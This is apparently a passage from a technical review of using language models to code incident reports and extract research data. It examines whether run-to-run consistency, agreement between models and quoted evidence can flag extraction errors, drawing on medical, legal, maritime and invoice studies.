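Average accuracy and average agreement, reported separately, usually don't determine the capture rate, which is the share of errors flagged by a mismatch between runs. Suppose a model's first run is right on 80 of 100 extractions, and a second run matches it on 80. The 20 mismatches could be exactly the 20 errors, or they could all be extractions that the first run got right. The averages do limit the capture rate when errors outnumber mismatches. With 40 errors and 20 mismatches, at least 20 errors go unflagged.

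None of the studies of incident reports below uses the fourth design. The evidence on flagging comes from medical papers and invoices.

### Stated events and inferred causes

Denecke and Paula (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, ran Gemma-2, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters, on a laptop. It read 10,063 reports from CIRRNET, the Swiss national database of critical incidents in healthcare, and named the event, its cause and any contributing factors in each. One author then checked the output for 100 reports:

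| | Correct | Incorrect | Incomplete | Not in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 90% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Cause | 84% | 6% | 7% | 3% |
| Contributing factors | 72% | 17% | 2% | 9% |

(The abstract gives 92% for events.) Reporters nearly always state what happened, but they often don't say why. One reporter wrote that a patient received oxycodone instead of Oxynorm and added only "Monitoring of the patient", presumably what the staff did next. The model listed "Lack of Double-Check System" and "Inadequate Patient Monitoring" as contributing factors. The report doesn't mention a double check, and in the second factor the model seems to have turned the staff's response into a failure.

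Denecke and Paula also list missing double checks as a recurring theme across the whole database. They don't report how many of those mentions the text supports, so some may come from the model's tendency to add plausible factors. Because their study has no repeated runs, it can't show whether the model would add the same unsupported factor again.

The check was fairly light. A second author looked at only 20 of the 100 reports, and both authors judged the model's output instead of first coding the reports independently. A reader who starts from a plausible label may accept it too easily and may miss a factor the model left out.

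Gemma-2 is also a small, old model, but accuracy still falls on harder fields with newer models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on extracting 22 fields from 91 papers. Accuracy was 89–93% on simple categories, 47–63% on fields of medium complexity, and 3–16% on fields that needed clinical judgment or information from several sections.

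Those figures exaggerate the drop because they count only exact matches with the experts' entries. All four models scored zero on the field for each paper's main performance metric because the experts had recorded it in a different form. This mismatch would probably recur on every run, so the field would show perfect consistency even though none of its answers counted as correct.

In the US, the SafeMTS programme collects near-miss reports from shipping companies. In *Applying Large Language Models to Maritime Near-Miss Safety Data Analysis*, Lemons, Bohlman and colleagues used language models to extract causal factors from over 19,000 records. The share of records with a causal factor rose from under 2% to nearly 100%. They report "over 85% accuracy" but don't explain how they measured it or on how many records.

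The rise in coverage isn't evidence of quality, because a model that guessed a cause for every record would also reach 100%. One of their sample reports shows how much the coding depends on judgment. Someone moving a chair on the bridge of a tug bumped an unprotected switch, which closed three watertight doors in the engine spaces. The crew had run cables through two of them. The system coded the bump as "Carelessness", but an expert might blame the switch, which the crew covered immediately afterwards. The system also coded "Failure to Follow Procedure", although the reporter recommended a *new* procedure for locking the doors while cables run through them.

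Accuracy on one set of documents does not reliably predict accuracy on another, even with the same software. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* describes a GPT-4o system that reached 72.6% accuracy on the dataset used to develop it and 96.3% on an external one. One would normally expect higher accuracy on the development dataset, and the most likely explanation is that the external dataset was easier.

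### How often the answer changes

The AI Incident Tracker codes news reports about failures and misuse of AI under five taxonomies, including one for the severity of harm and one for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of 10 incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same rating across runs 94% of the time on average over the five taxonomies. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was the least consistent at 69%.

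If any change between runs triggers a flag, experts would review roughly 6% of Opus's ratings and 31% of Haiku's. These rates don't show which model makes fewer errors. Haiku was the least consistent of the eight models, but it was one of the three that most clearly beat the human baseline on harm severity.

That baseline is easier to beat than it sounds because it measures the two reviewers' agreement with each other, while the models are scored on agreement with the consensus. The reviewers coded each incident separately, then settled their differences to produce the consensus labels. Suppose they agree on 6 of 10 incidents, and the consensus adopts each reviewer's label on 2 of the other 4. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on 8 incidents, but the baseline is 6. A model that matches the consensus on 7 would exceed the human baseline while doing worse than both reviewers.

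The reviewers also disagreed substantially. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses on an ordered scale as partial agreement, was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels. On the risk levels, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline after the researchers added five clarifications to the prompt, but they developed and tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

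A model can also be consistent because it rarely commits itself. In *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy*, Davoudi, Romkes and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 numerical measurements of how eight children walk, not narrative reports. Its decisions were more than 90% consistent over three runs. When asked which of 12 surgical procedures each child needed, it answered only "no" or "need more information", never "yes". Two surgeons rated its answers on one of the procedures at 31% and 25% of the maximum score.

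#### Early results from systematic reviews

A systematic review combines the results of published studies, which requires extracting the same fields from every paper. Schmidt, Hair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, ran GPT-4 twice at temperature zero on 30 abstracts. Free-text answers were identical 69% of the time, slightly different 23% and substantively different 7%. Yes/no answers and numbers did not change between runs.

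Reviewers marked seven of those unchanging answers as incorrect. These answers covered whether the study involved humans, how many subjects it had and how many groups it compared, and a second run would have flagged none of them. This is a weak test of self-consistency because the model ran at temperature zero, but it shows that an analyst can't compare the stability of a number with the stability of a sentence.

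*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2024 models on 36 sepsis studies in three sessions. Background fields describe a study's design, patients and treatment, while outcome fields hold results such as the number of deaths in each group.

| | Background: consistent | Background: no error | Outcomes: consistent | Outcomes: no error |
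|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 76% | 82% | 45% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 90% | 92% | 66% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% | 90% | 57% | 28% |

All three models were less consistent and less accurate on outcomes, which supports using consistency to find the difficult fields. However, a more consistent model was not always more accurate, since Gemini was more consistent than ChatGPT-4o on outcomes but far less accurate.

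Gemini was wrong on 72% of outcome entries and changed its answer between runs on 43%. At least 29% of these entries were therefore wrong but consistent, so flagging every changed answer for review could have caught at most 60% of the errors. More than 90% of the outcome errors were missing values, so Gemini probably left many of the same entries blank in each run.

These models are long out of date. Oami and colleagues also used the public web interfaces without controlling the temperature or the model version, so software updates may have caused some of the changes between sessions.

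### Consistency and correctness in court decisions

Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, provide the most detailed field-by-field comparison, using a current model. They ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra twice, at a temperature of 1, on descriptions of 200 drink- and drug-driving offences from Slovak judgments. To create the gold labels, two law students annotated each description, and another person settled their disagreements without seeing the model's output.

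The first four columns of figures below are Cohen's kappa. Accuracy is the share of the model's values that match the gold label.

| Field | Two students | Two runs | Model and GPT-5 | Model and gold | Accuracy | Highest possible capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 94.5% | no limit |
| Licence status | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 65.5% | 29% |
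| Type of road | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 76.2% | 50% |
| Substance used | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 92.3% | no limit |
| Measuring method | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 63.9% | 58% |
| Reason for the police check | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 15.6% | 39% |
| Refused testing | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 66.7% | no limit |

In every field, the model's repeated runs agreed with each other more than with the gold labels. The gap was tiny for the substance used and very large for the reason for the police check.

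The last column is calculated from the paper's figures, assuming the kappas and accuracies cover the same descriptions. Kappa is never higher than raw agreement, so a kappa of 0.90 for licence status means that the two runs differed on at most 10% of descriptions. The model was wrong on 34.5%, so flagging every difference between the runs could catch at most 29% of the errors (10/34.5). Where the table gives no limit, the runs may have differed often enough to expose every error, but the averages can't show whether they did.

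Some of the errors come from ambiguity in how to code the judgments. The students disagreed about whether erratic driving, as the reason for a check, counts as suspected intoxication or as a traffic violation. Licence status depends on whether a coder may assume that a driver has a valid licence when the judgment doesn't mention one. A model that codes such a case one way will tend to code it the same way in the next run. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the model's errors, because the students' kappa of 0.47 on the reason for the check is still much higher than the model's 0.12 against the gold labels.

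Low consistency between runs helped to identify the difficult fields. The two least consistent fields are also the two on which the model agreed least with the gold labels. Across all seven fields, the rank correlation between consistency and agreement with the gold labels is 0.61. Agreement with GPT-5 has a higher correlation with gold-label agreement, at 0.93. The correlation for GPT-5 mini, which the table omits, is only about 0.25, probably because many of those disagreements were the smaller model's mistakes. Seven fields are too few for firm conclusions, but a strong second model seems to be a better guide to problem fields than a second run.

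Revising an earlier version of the instructions raised the model's accuracy over these seven fields from 52% to 70%, and its accuracy on the substance used from 40% to 92%. The gold labels for the two versions came from separate annotation rounds, so cleaner labels may account for part of the gain. Accuracy on the reason for the check fell from 22% to 16% after the revision.

Agreement was much higher on a second set of 200 descriptions, about people who drove despite a ban. Here the instructions posed direct questions with closed categories or fixed formats:

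| Field | Two students | Two runs | Model and gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of offence | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Time of offence | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Length of ban | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Location of issuing authority | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Type of issuing authority | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Date of decision | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Date decision took effect | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Vehicle type | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
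| Municipality | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Place of offence | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Additional traffic violation | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The two least consistent fields are again the two least accurate. Most of the other fields are dates, durations and authorities that appear explicitly in the judgment.

Additional traffic violations are rare, and the usual mistake is to overlook them. In 18 of the 21 cases where the students differed, one had recorded a violation and the other hadn't. Knap and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the model's output. Of these fields, this one is the most like a contributing factor in an incident report, which may also appear in a few words of a longer narrative. But the kappa between the students was 0.10, so the gold labels for this field are uncertain, and some of the model's apparent errors may be correct.

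A field that people disagree on can still be easy for a model. The students' kappa for vehicle type was only 0.35 because they handled partly anonymized sentences differently, but the model was nearly always right on this field.

### Two models reading the same paper

Several research groups have copied the usual practice of systematic reviews, in which two people extract the data separately and then compare. The best results for agreement come from Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*. A living review is updated as new trials appear. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both at temperature zero, extract 23 fields from publications on prostate-cancer trials.

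On the 17 test publications, the models agreed on 342 of 391 answers, and 94% of those were correct. On the 49 answers where they disagreed, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. Treating disagreement as a flag gives approximately these results:

| | GPT-4-turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 13% | 13% |
| Flagged answers that are wrong | 59% | 50% |
| Capture rate | 58% | 54% |
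| Error rate of the passed set | 6% | 6% |

The figures are approximate because the accuracies are averages over publications. An expert who reviewed one answer in eight would have found more than half of the errors, and at least half of the reviews would have led to a correction. That compares well with the exam-question audits, possibly because many of these fields are numbers or short facts, which two models can get wrong in many different ways.

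Disagreement was especially useful for detecting invented content, which appeared in 27% of GPT-4-turbo's and 41% of Claude's answers where the two models disagreed, but in only 0.25% of the answers on which they agreed. Average precision on the agreed answers was 1.00 and average recall was 0.92, so the errors the models shared were almost always omissions of something the paper reports.

Khan and colleagues then showed each model the other's answer and asked it to check. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49 disputed answers, and 76% of those 25 were correct. Accepting them would cut the expert's reviews from 49 to 24, but would add about six errors to the roughly 21 that had already passed without review. That may be acceptable for counting common causes, but probably isn't for rare and serious ones.

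Newer models have not removed the shared omissions. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro 3*, compared the two models on 384 fields from eight papers about repeat knee surgery in young patients. A surgical resident graded each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect:

| | Fields |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 315 |
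| Both partly correct | 28 |
| Both incorrect | 15 |
| One correct, the other not fully correct | 24 |
| One partly correct, the other incorrect | 2 |

Vivekanantha and colleagues emphasize that at least one model was fully correct on 365 fields, or 95.1%, but their own counts add up to 339, or 88.3%. Either figure is of limited use to an analyst, who doesn't know in advance which model is right.

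Disagreement between models can't flag an imperfect answer that they share. GPT-5.2 was not fully correct on 56 fields. The paper reports 342 fields on which the models gave the same correct or partly correct response, so about 27 of these must be shared incomplete answers. Flagging disagreements could then have caught at most 29 of GPT-5.2's 56 imperfect answers, and as few as 14 if the models also gave identical wrong answers on the 15 fields that both got wrong. Between 8% and 12% of the answers that passed without review would have been incomplete or wrong.

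Most of the errors were small omissions, such as leaving out one of several graft types, and some would not matter in a final analysis. The resident could see which answers came from the models while grading them, which may have affected the grades. Running both models cost $3.22 in total, less than a cent per field, so cost is not a strong reason to leave out the second model.

### Two prompts reading the same invoice

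An analyst with only one model can still get a second reading by changing the task. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tests this idea with ExtractConf, a system that estimates whether each value GPT-4o extracted from a business invoice is correct. Kumar works for Perfios, a software company.

The first prompt, called Hunter, names a field and asks for its value. Kumar expects the model to fill every field in response, inventing a value when the invoice has none. The second, Mapper, asks the model to scan the whole document and list the most prominent values it finds for the target fields. With this prompt, the model should invent fewer values but miss more, especially details in small print. When Hunter returns a value and Mapper doesn't, the model may have produced the value only because the prompt asked for it.

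The same pair of prompts would suit incident coding. The Hunter prompt would be "Did inadequate training contribute to this incident?", and the Mapper prompt would be "Which factors does this report describe?" Running the Hunter prompt ten times would not produce a list of the factors. Because the two prompts are worded differently, agreement between their answers is not self-consistency in the strict sense.

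Kumar had 1,339 extracted fields, of which about 27% were wrong. He trained a classifier on 1,072 of them and tested it on the other 267. ExtractConf's full version combines 40 features, including some from optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a scanned image into text:

| Signal | Trained on labelled fields | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | No | 0.692 | 0.146 |
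| Average token probability | No | 0.705 | 0.145 |
| Agreement of five Hunter samples | No | 0.744 | 0.138 |
| Agreement of Hunter and Mapper | Yes | 0.828 | 0.102 |
| Token probabilities and their spread | Yes | 0.880 | 0.076 |
| OCR features | Yes | 0.896 | 0.079 |
| All features except Mapper's | Yes | 0.911 | 0.065 |
| All features | Yes | 0.928 | 0.043 |

Kumar concludes that self-consistency fails as a signal for routing fields to review. The results don't support so strong a conclusion, because the three weakest signals are also the three that had no training. Training makes a large difference. A plain average of token probabilities has an AUROC of 0.705, while a classifier trained on several statistics about them and the type of field has an AUROC of 0.880. Kumar trained no such classifier on the agreement of the five samples. Kumar also drew each sample's temperature at random between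 0 and 1, so some samples had little room to vary.

Self-consistency has an AUROC 0.039 higher than the plain token average, but this advantage is equally uncertain. The test set contains only about 71 wrong fields, so an AUROC near 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.03.

Kumar's headline figure of 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts 80% of the fields can't be right as stated, because only about 73% of all fields are correct. Even if the system accepted every correct field before any wrong one, its accuracy at 80% couldn't exceed 92%. The abstract instead gives 99.1% as the accuracy of the "top confidence band", which is possible if that band is small enough.

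The AURC of 0.043 raises a similar doubt. With 71 errors in 267 fields, a perfect ordering has an AURC of about 0.039. An AUROC of 0.928 means that about 1,000 of the 13,916 pairs of a right and a wrong field are in the wrong order. Each of these adds at least $1/267^2$ to the AURC, so the AURC should be at least about 0.053. Either Kumar calculated AURC in an unusual way or one of the two figures is wrong. The full system probably ranks fields better than the untrained signals, but it is unclear by how much.

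The gain from the second prompt is also hard to isolate. Adding Mapper's features raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928. Kumar credits this increase to the agreement between the two readings, but the features also include Mapper's token probabilities and the sharpness of the image where it found the value.

Incident reports typed into a form have no OCR errors or blurred print, so the strongest single group of features in this test would be unavailable. The most relevant figure for an incident analyst is therefore the 0.828 for agreement between the two prompts, although it comes from a trained classifier that also used the type of field as an input.

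### New document types

Any trained score depends on the documents it learned from. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Quantiphi examined what happens when the documents change. Their system adds confidence scores to values that another model has already extracted, and it doesn't use repeated runs. A small vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, locates each value on the page. A classifier then estimates separate probabilities that the value is right and that the location is right.

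The separate scores are useful because a correct value can come with the wrong location, and the reverse. Here are the results for the value score, with Gemini 3 Flash as the extractor and a threshold of 0.90 for accepting a field:

| Documents | Correct overall | AUROC | Fields accepted | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same types as in training | 60% | 0.94 | 45% | 94.5% |
| Shareholding notices | 77% | 0.61 | 34% | 82% |
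| Foreign-agent registrations | 86% | 0.78 | 16% | 98% |

The score is excellent on familiar documents. On the shareholding notices, however, the system sends two thirds of the fields to an expert, and the third it accepts is only slightly more accurate than the full set. The same pattern appeared when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the original extractor, so changing the documents seems to matter more than changing the model.

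Further training on about 120 labelled fields from the new documents restored much of the location score's lost performance. Its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.91 on the notices and from 0.68 to 0.83 on the registrations. This suggests labelling a local sample before relying on a score trained on another hospital's reports. Agreement between runs needs no training, so it can't fail in this way, but the share of errors it catches can still change with the documents.

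A score can also have a high AUROC and still be unusable. In one configuration, the vision-language model had not been trained to locate values and located only 2% of them correctly on the notices. The location score reached an AUROC of 0.98 because it rated nearly everything as wrong and was nearly always right. At a threshold of 0.50, it would have accepted 1% of the fields.

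## Experiments on the stability and quality of cited evidence

A quotation attached to a label raises four separate questions, and each needs its own check:

| Question | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Does the passage occur in the report? | Search the text for it |
| Do repeated runs quote the same passage? | Measure the overlap between runs |
| Does the passage support the label? | Have a person or another model read it against the label's definition |
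| Did the label depend on the passage? | Delete the passage and run the prompt again |

Evidence stability shows only whether repeated runs cite the same evidence. A model can quote a genuine passage every time and still assign the wrong label. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo read hospital admission notes and decide whether each patient had lived in a nursing home or similar facility in the past year, because such patients often carry resistant bacteria. For one patient, the model wrongly answered yes, quoting the words "found by caregiver this am with some confusion". The words are in the note, but people who live at home can have caregivers too.

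The model would probably have given the same answer again. The researchers ran the prompt on about 1,000 notes once a day for five days at temperature zero, and the yes/no answers had a kappa of 0.98 across the runs. They didn't compare the quotations between days. If the model quoted the caregiver sentence every time, self-consistency and evidence stability would both be 1, and the error would enter the passed set.

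### Genuine quotations behind wrong labels

Goodman and colleagues checked 117 of the model's explanations against the notes, a sample of 50 plus all 67 cases in which the model and the human reviewers disagreed. Every quotation was accurate. On a second look, 37 of the 67 disagreements were the reviewers' mistakes. That leaves about 30 explanations attached to a wrong or disputed label, and searching the notes for the quotations would not have flagged any of them.

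Many of these errors came from the definition of a care facility. In one hospital group, six of the 21 false positives involved retirement or independent-living facilities, which the study did not count as care facilities, and three involved a recommendation for future care. A reader can recognise such mistakes in seconds from the quotation. The researchers clarified the definition in the prompt and tested the revised prompt on notes from another hospital. The share of unexposed patients the model classified correctly rose from 93% to 96%, while the share of exposed patients it found fell from 96% to 94%.

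Large current models rarely misquote. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 synthetic questions from four clinical guidelines and support every claim with a verbatim quotation. Allowing for differences in formatting and ellipses, they found all of Claude Opus 5's quotations in the cited sections, but only 69% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. SmolLM2's low rate on accident narratives is therefore weak evidence about large models, but an analyst who picks a small model to save money still needs to check its quotations.

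Invented excerpts also occur in safety work. Cheng, Doberstein and Mosleh (2026), in *LLM-Based Extraction of Causal Relationships among Organizational Factors*, had GPT-5-mini read 266 publications from nine fields, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. The prompt listed 38 causal relationships, such as the effect of training on knowledge. The model returned 1,538 records, each with the label of a relationship it had found, a direct excerpt and an explanation. The paper reports that some excerpts were fabricated, and that some were irrelevant, showed no causal link or didn't fit the explanation.

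The paper gives no rate for any of these problems. Its figure of 96.4% is the share of records whose label was on the list, and Cheng and colleagues warn against reading it as accuracy. A text search could easily have measured the rate of invented excerpts. It would need to run on the text the model received, because a genuine excerpt might not match the original PDF after the software had removed tables, captions and special characters.

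### Steady verdicts with changing reasons

The most direct measurement of how models' reasons shift between runs is in *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), which studied models that check whether other models' output follows instructions. Four models wrote performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees. The same four then judged all 320 texts against yes/no criteria, such as "Is the word count at most 200?", and gave a justification each time. Each model judged every text 90 times at temperature zero.

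The yes/no verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average, but the justifications varied much more. To measure this, Shergadwala reduced each justification to its core: the number for a counting task, the words in quotation marks for a task about specific phrases, and otherwise the text without punctuation and common words. An embedding model converted each core into a vector, and clustering software linked those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Reasoning stability is the size of the largest cluster:

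$$R_{\text{stab}} = \frac{\text{runs in the largest cluster}}{\text{all runs}} \times 100$$

| Criterion | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| The career statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| The review avoids absolute terms | 47% |
| The headline is a punchy slogan | 83% |
| The career statement names at least two listed skills | 92% |
| The review repeats the employee's listed strengths verbatim | 98% |

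The threshold of 0.95 is strict because the vectors for "155" and "156" are very close, and a looser threshold would merge different word counts. But Shergadwala applied the same threshold to prose, where it can treat two justifications as different when they make the same point in different words. Atil and colleagues found that a model's wording varies far more than its answers even at temperature zero, so some of the low scores for tone and style may reflect only differences in phrasing.

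The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs, a cluster of one already makes up 20%, so the score can't fall much lower. The word-count criterion scored 33% with five runs and 19% with 90. The score for a check for valid JSON, a data format, rose from 69% to 88%, possibly because the software can link two justifications through a chain of similar ones, and more runs supply more links. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

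The near-perfect agreement on verdicts is less impressive than it looks, because nearly uniform answers inflate raw agreement, as they did for the aviation reviewers. On whether a headline began with an active verb, agreement was 99.8% but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.52. Shergadwala reasonably treats the low kappa as an artefact of the nearly uniform answers, but such answers are also a weak test of stability. Shergadwala didn't check accuracy, so we can't tell from the results whether the verdicts with shifting reasons were wrong more often.

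### When a change of passage points to an error

A text has one correct word count. If one run gives 155 words and the next gives 160, at least one is wrong. If the largest cluster holds 19% of the runs, at least about 80% of the counts are wrong. The verdict can still be right, since both numbers are below 200. The same reasoning applies to an incident report when the evidence is a single fact, such as the number of people injured or the time of a failure. If the quoted time changes between runs, the model has misread something in at least one of them.

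For the "action-oriented" criterion, one run might cite "transform" and another "lead", and both words could be good evidence. The drone report's two sentences about the spotter are a similar case. A change in the cited passage is therefore more informative for labels that rest on one specific fact than for broad labels such as "poor coordination", which several sentences can support.

When a label says that something is absent, there is no obvious passage to cite as evidence. For example, a review that avoids absolute terms has no passage that shows this, which may explain some of the 47% above. In the care-facility study, the explanation for a "no" was sometimes that the note didn't mention a facility, or that the patient had been eating alone at a restaurant. Having the model answer "present" or "absent" for every factor gives omissions a self-consistency score, but their evidence stability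 still isn't meaningful.

People also choose different evidence for the same conclusion. For *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), pairs of annotators marked the claims in 30 research papers and the sentences that supported them. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for claims and 0.30 for evidence. Evidence made up less than 0.3% of the text, and when marked sentences are this rare, kappa almost equals the proportion of one annotator's sentences that the other also marked, here roughly 30%. That is about 0.18 on the overlap scale used for the drone report, counting sentences instead of words.

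A threshold of 0.7 would flag nearly all of this careful human work. Agreement would probably be higher on a half-page narrative than on a research paper, but this result is a reason not to reuse a threshold from self-consistency, where 0.7 means something quite different.

Sometimes only the start or end of the cited passage changes. *RIGOURATE* (2026) had several language models select evidence from research papers by sentence number. The models usually agreed on the core evidence and disagreed mostly about how much surrounding context to include. *RIGOURATE* compared different models, but repeated runs of one model can vary in the same way, as the long and short quotations about the frozen video link did. Showing the expert the words that all the quotations share would help distinguish these cases from real changes of evidence.

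### Quoting before labelling

Asking for evidence can also change the labels. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, used GPT-4.1 to label replies in simulated customer-service conversations. One label marked whether a reply stated a constraint, such as a rule that customers can only cancel a whole order. They instructed the model to copy an exact passage before deciding on the label, and to answer "absent" if it couldn't find one.

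As a side check, the researchers labelled the conversations twice with this requirement and twice without it, and computed kappa between the two passes:

| Label | No evidence required | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Options available | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Consequence | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Information retrieved unprompted | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Customer must decide something | 0.93 | 0.94 |

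The last label is a useful comparison because the prompt never required a quotation for it. Its kappa hardly changed, but it had little room to improve.

These figures compare the model only with itself, so they show that its labels became more consistent but not whether they became more accurate. Accuracy may have improved too, since a model that has to find a passage may guess less. But the instructions also told the model to mark anything implied as "absent", which leads it to label many borderline cases the same way every time, whether or not that label is right. Organizational causes are often only implied in incident reports, so the same rule could make the model consistently omit "inadequate supervision" where it had been uncertain before.

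If the label's frequency stays the same, a rise in kappa from 0.71 to 0.87 means about 55% fewer disagreements between passes, and therefore about 55% fewer flags. This saves the experts time if the requirement removed errors. If it only made the errors consistent, the experts would see fewer of them than before. Comparing the extractions from both versions of the prompt with expert labels would show which happened.

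### Scoring whether the passage supports the label

An *entailment check* tests support directly. A model receives the quotation and a statement, such as "A communication failure contributed to this incident", and decides whether the quotation establishes the statement, contradicts it or does neither. Zhang and colleagues used a language model for this, after validating it against human judgments. It saw the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the rest of the guideline. They then searched the sections that the answering model had read for better quotations:

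| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always quoted correctly, but its quotations fully supported only 37% of its claims. Nearly all the others had partial support, meaning that the quotation covered only some details of the claim.

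An analyst who flagged every claim that its quotation did not fully support would send 61% of Opus's claims to an expert, in addition to the few without a usable quotation. For about four in five of the 61%, the guideline does contain full support, but the model quoted too little of it. Searching for a better passage before flagging would reduce the 61% to 13%. Asking for the shortest possible quotation makes overlap easier to measure but can leave out words needed to support the label. Labels such as "communication failure" contain less detail than a sentence of medical advice, so the gap between quoted and available support may be smaller in incident coding.

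A support check can catch errors that a text search misses. Cheng and colleagues show a record labeled "policy design affects decision-making", with an excerpt saying that an expedited process might help research keep pace with new technology. The reviewer rejected it because the excerpt is about the value of the research and doesn't address the relationship in the label.

The check depends on the information given to the checking model. The model has no basis for ruling out a retirement community as a care facility unless the prompt includes the definition. It also can't detect contrary evidence outside the quotation. For one note in the care-facility study, the extraction model answered yes because the allergy list cited a "rehab medication report". It didn't mention an earlier line saying that the patient lived at home with a caretaker, and the human reviewer had answered no. The quotation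 alone reasonably supports "yes", so the checking model needs the whole note, or at least an instruction to look for contrary passages.

#### Evidence scores for deciding what to defer

In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) used the quality of the evidence to decide which answers to accept from a model that answers questions about images. The model zooms in on part of the image, and the cropped region serves as its evidence, much like a quotation. A smaller model, the *selector*, then estimates whether the answer is correct, whether the crop shows the relevant region, and whether the answer fits what the crop shows. The confidence score is a weighted sum of the three estimates.

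The researchers trained the selector on questions with the relevant region already marked, and counted a crop as correct if it covered on average at least 75% of the marked area. Another model judged whether the answer fitted the crop, and people agreed with its judgment in 92% of 200 cases. The training answers all came from the model Pixel-Reasoner, but the selector also worked on answers from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, without access to their token probabilities.

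The table compares SIEVES with a selector trained only to predict correctness, which also saw the crops. Each coverage figure is the share of o3's answers that the selector could accept without exceeding the error limit:

| Image questions | Error limit | Coverage, correctness only | Coverage, SIEVES | AURC, correctness only | AURC, SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 5% | 0% | 23% | 0.097 | 0.084 |
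| HR-Bench-8k | 1% | 1% | 8% | 0.105 | 0.093 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 5% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.286 | 0.284 |
| VizWiz | 20% | 0% | 12% | 0.352 | 0.333 |
| AdVQA | 10% | 4% | 8% | 0.201 | 0.196 |

Scoring the evidence helped on all five sets. The improvement is large at strict error limits but small over the whole risk-coverage curve, and even with SIEVES most answers would go to an expert. The results for Gemini 3 Pro need more careful interpretation. On V* Bench, coverage rose from 41% to 95%, but Gemini was already right on 94.3% of the questions, so the selector had to remove very few errors to meet the 5% limit. On HR-Bench-8k, SIEVES had a slightly worse AURC for Gemini than the simpler selector.

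Rodriguez and Rohrbach criticise agreement between answers as expensive and too coarse, but they leave it out of their main comparison. Adapting their method to incident reports would require experts to mark the supporting passages in a training set, and a selector trained on one kind of report might do worse on another, as VERDICT's scores did on new documents. The approach still seems more promising than overlap alone because it scores the quality of the evidence.

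### Whether the label depended on the passage

A quotation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model used to reach the label. A relevant quotation isn't necessarily faithful, because a model that assigns a label by default will sometimes find a sentence that supports it.

A quotation written after the label can't have influenced it, though the model may still have relied on the quoted passage while processing the report. In the care-facility prompt, the yes or no came before the explanation. Li and colleagues asked for the quotation first, which allows it to affect the label but doesn't guarantee that it will.

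Shergadwala describes the inconsistent word counts as invented after the fact to justify a verdict, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The output format listed the justification before the answer, so the model may have miscounted and then compared its count with the limit. Both explanations predict unstable counts and stable verdicts.

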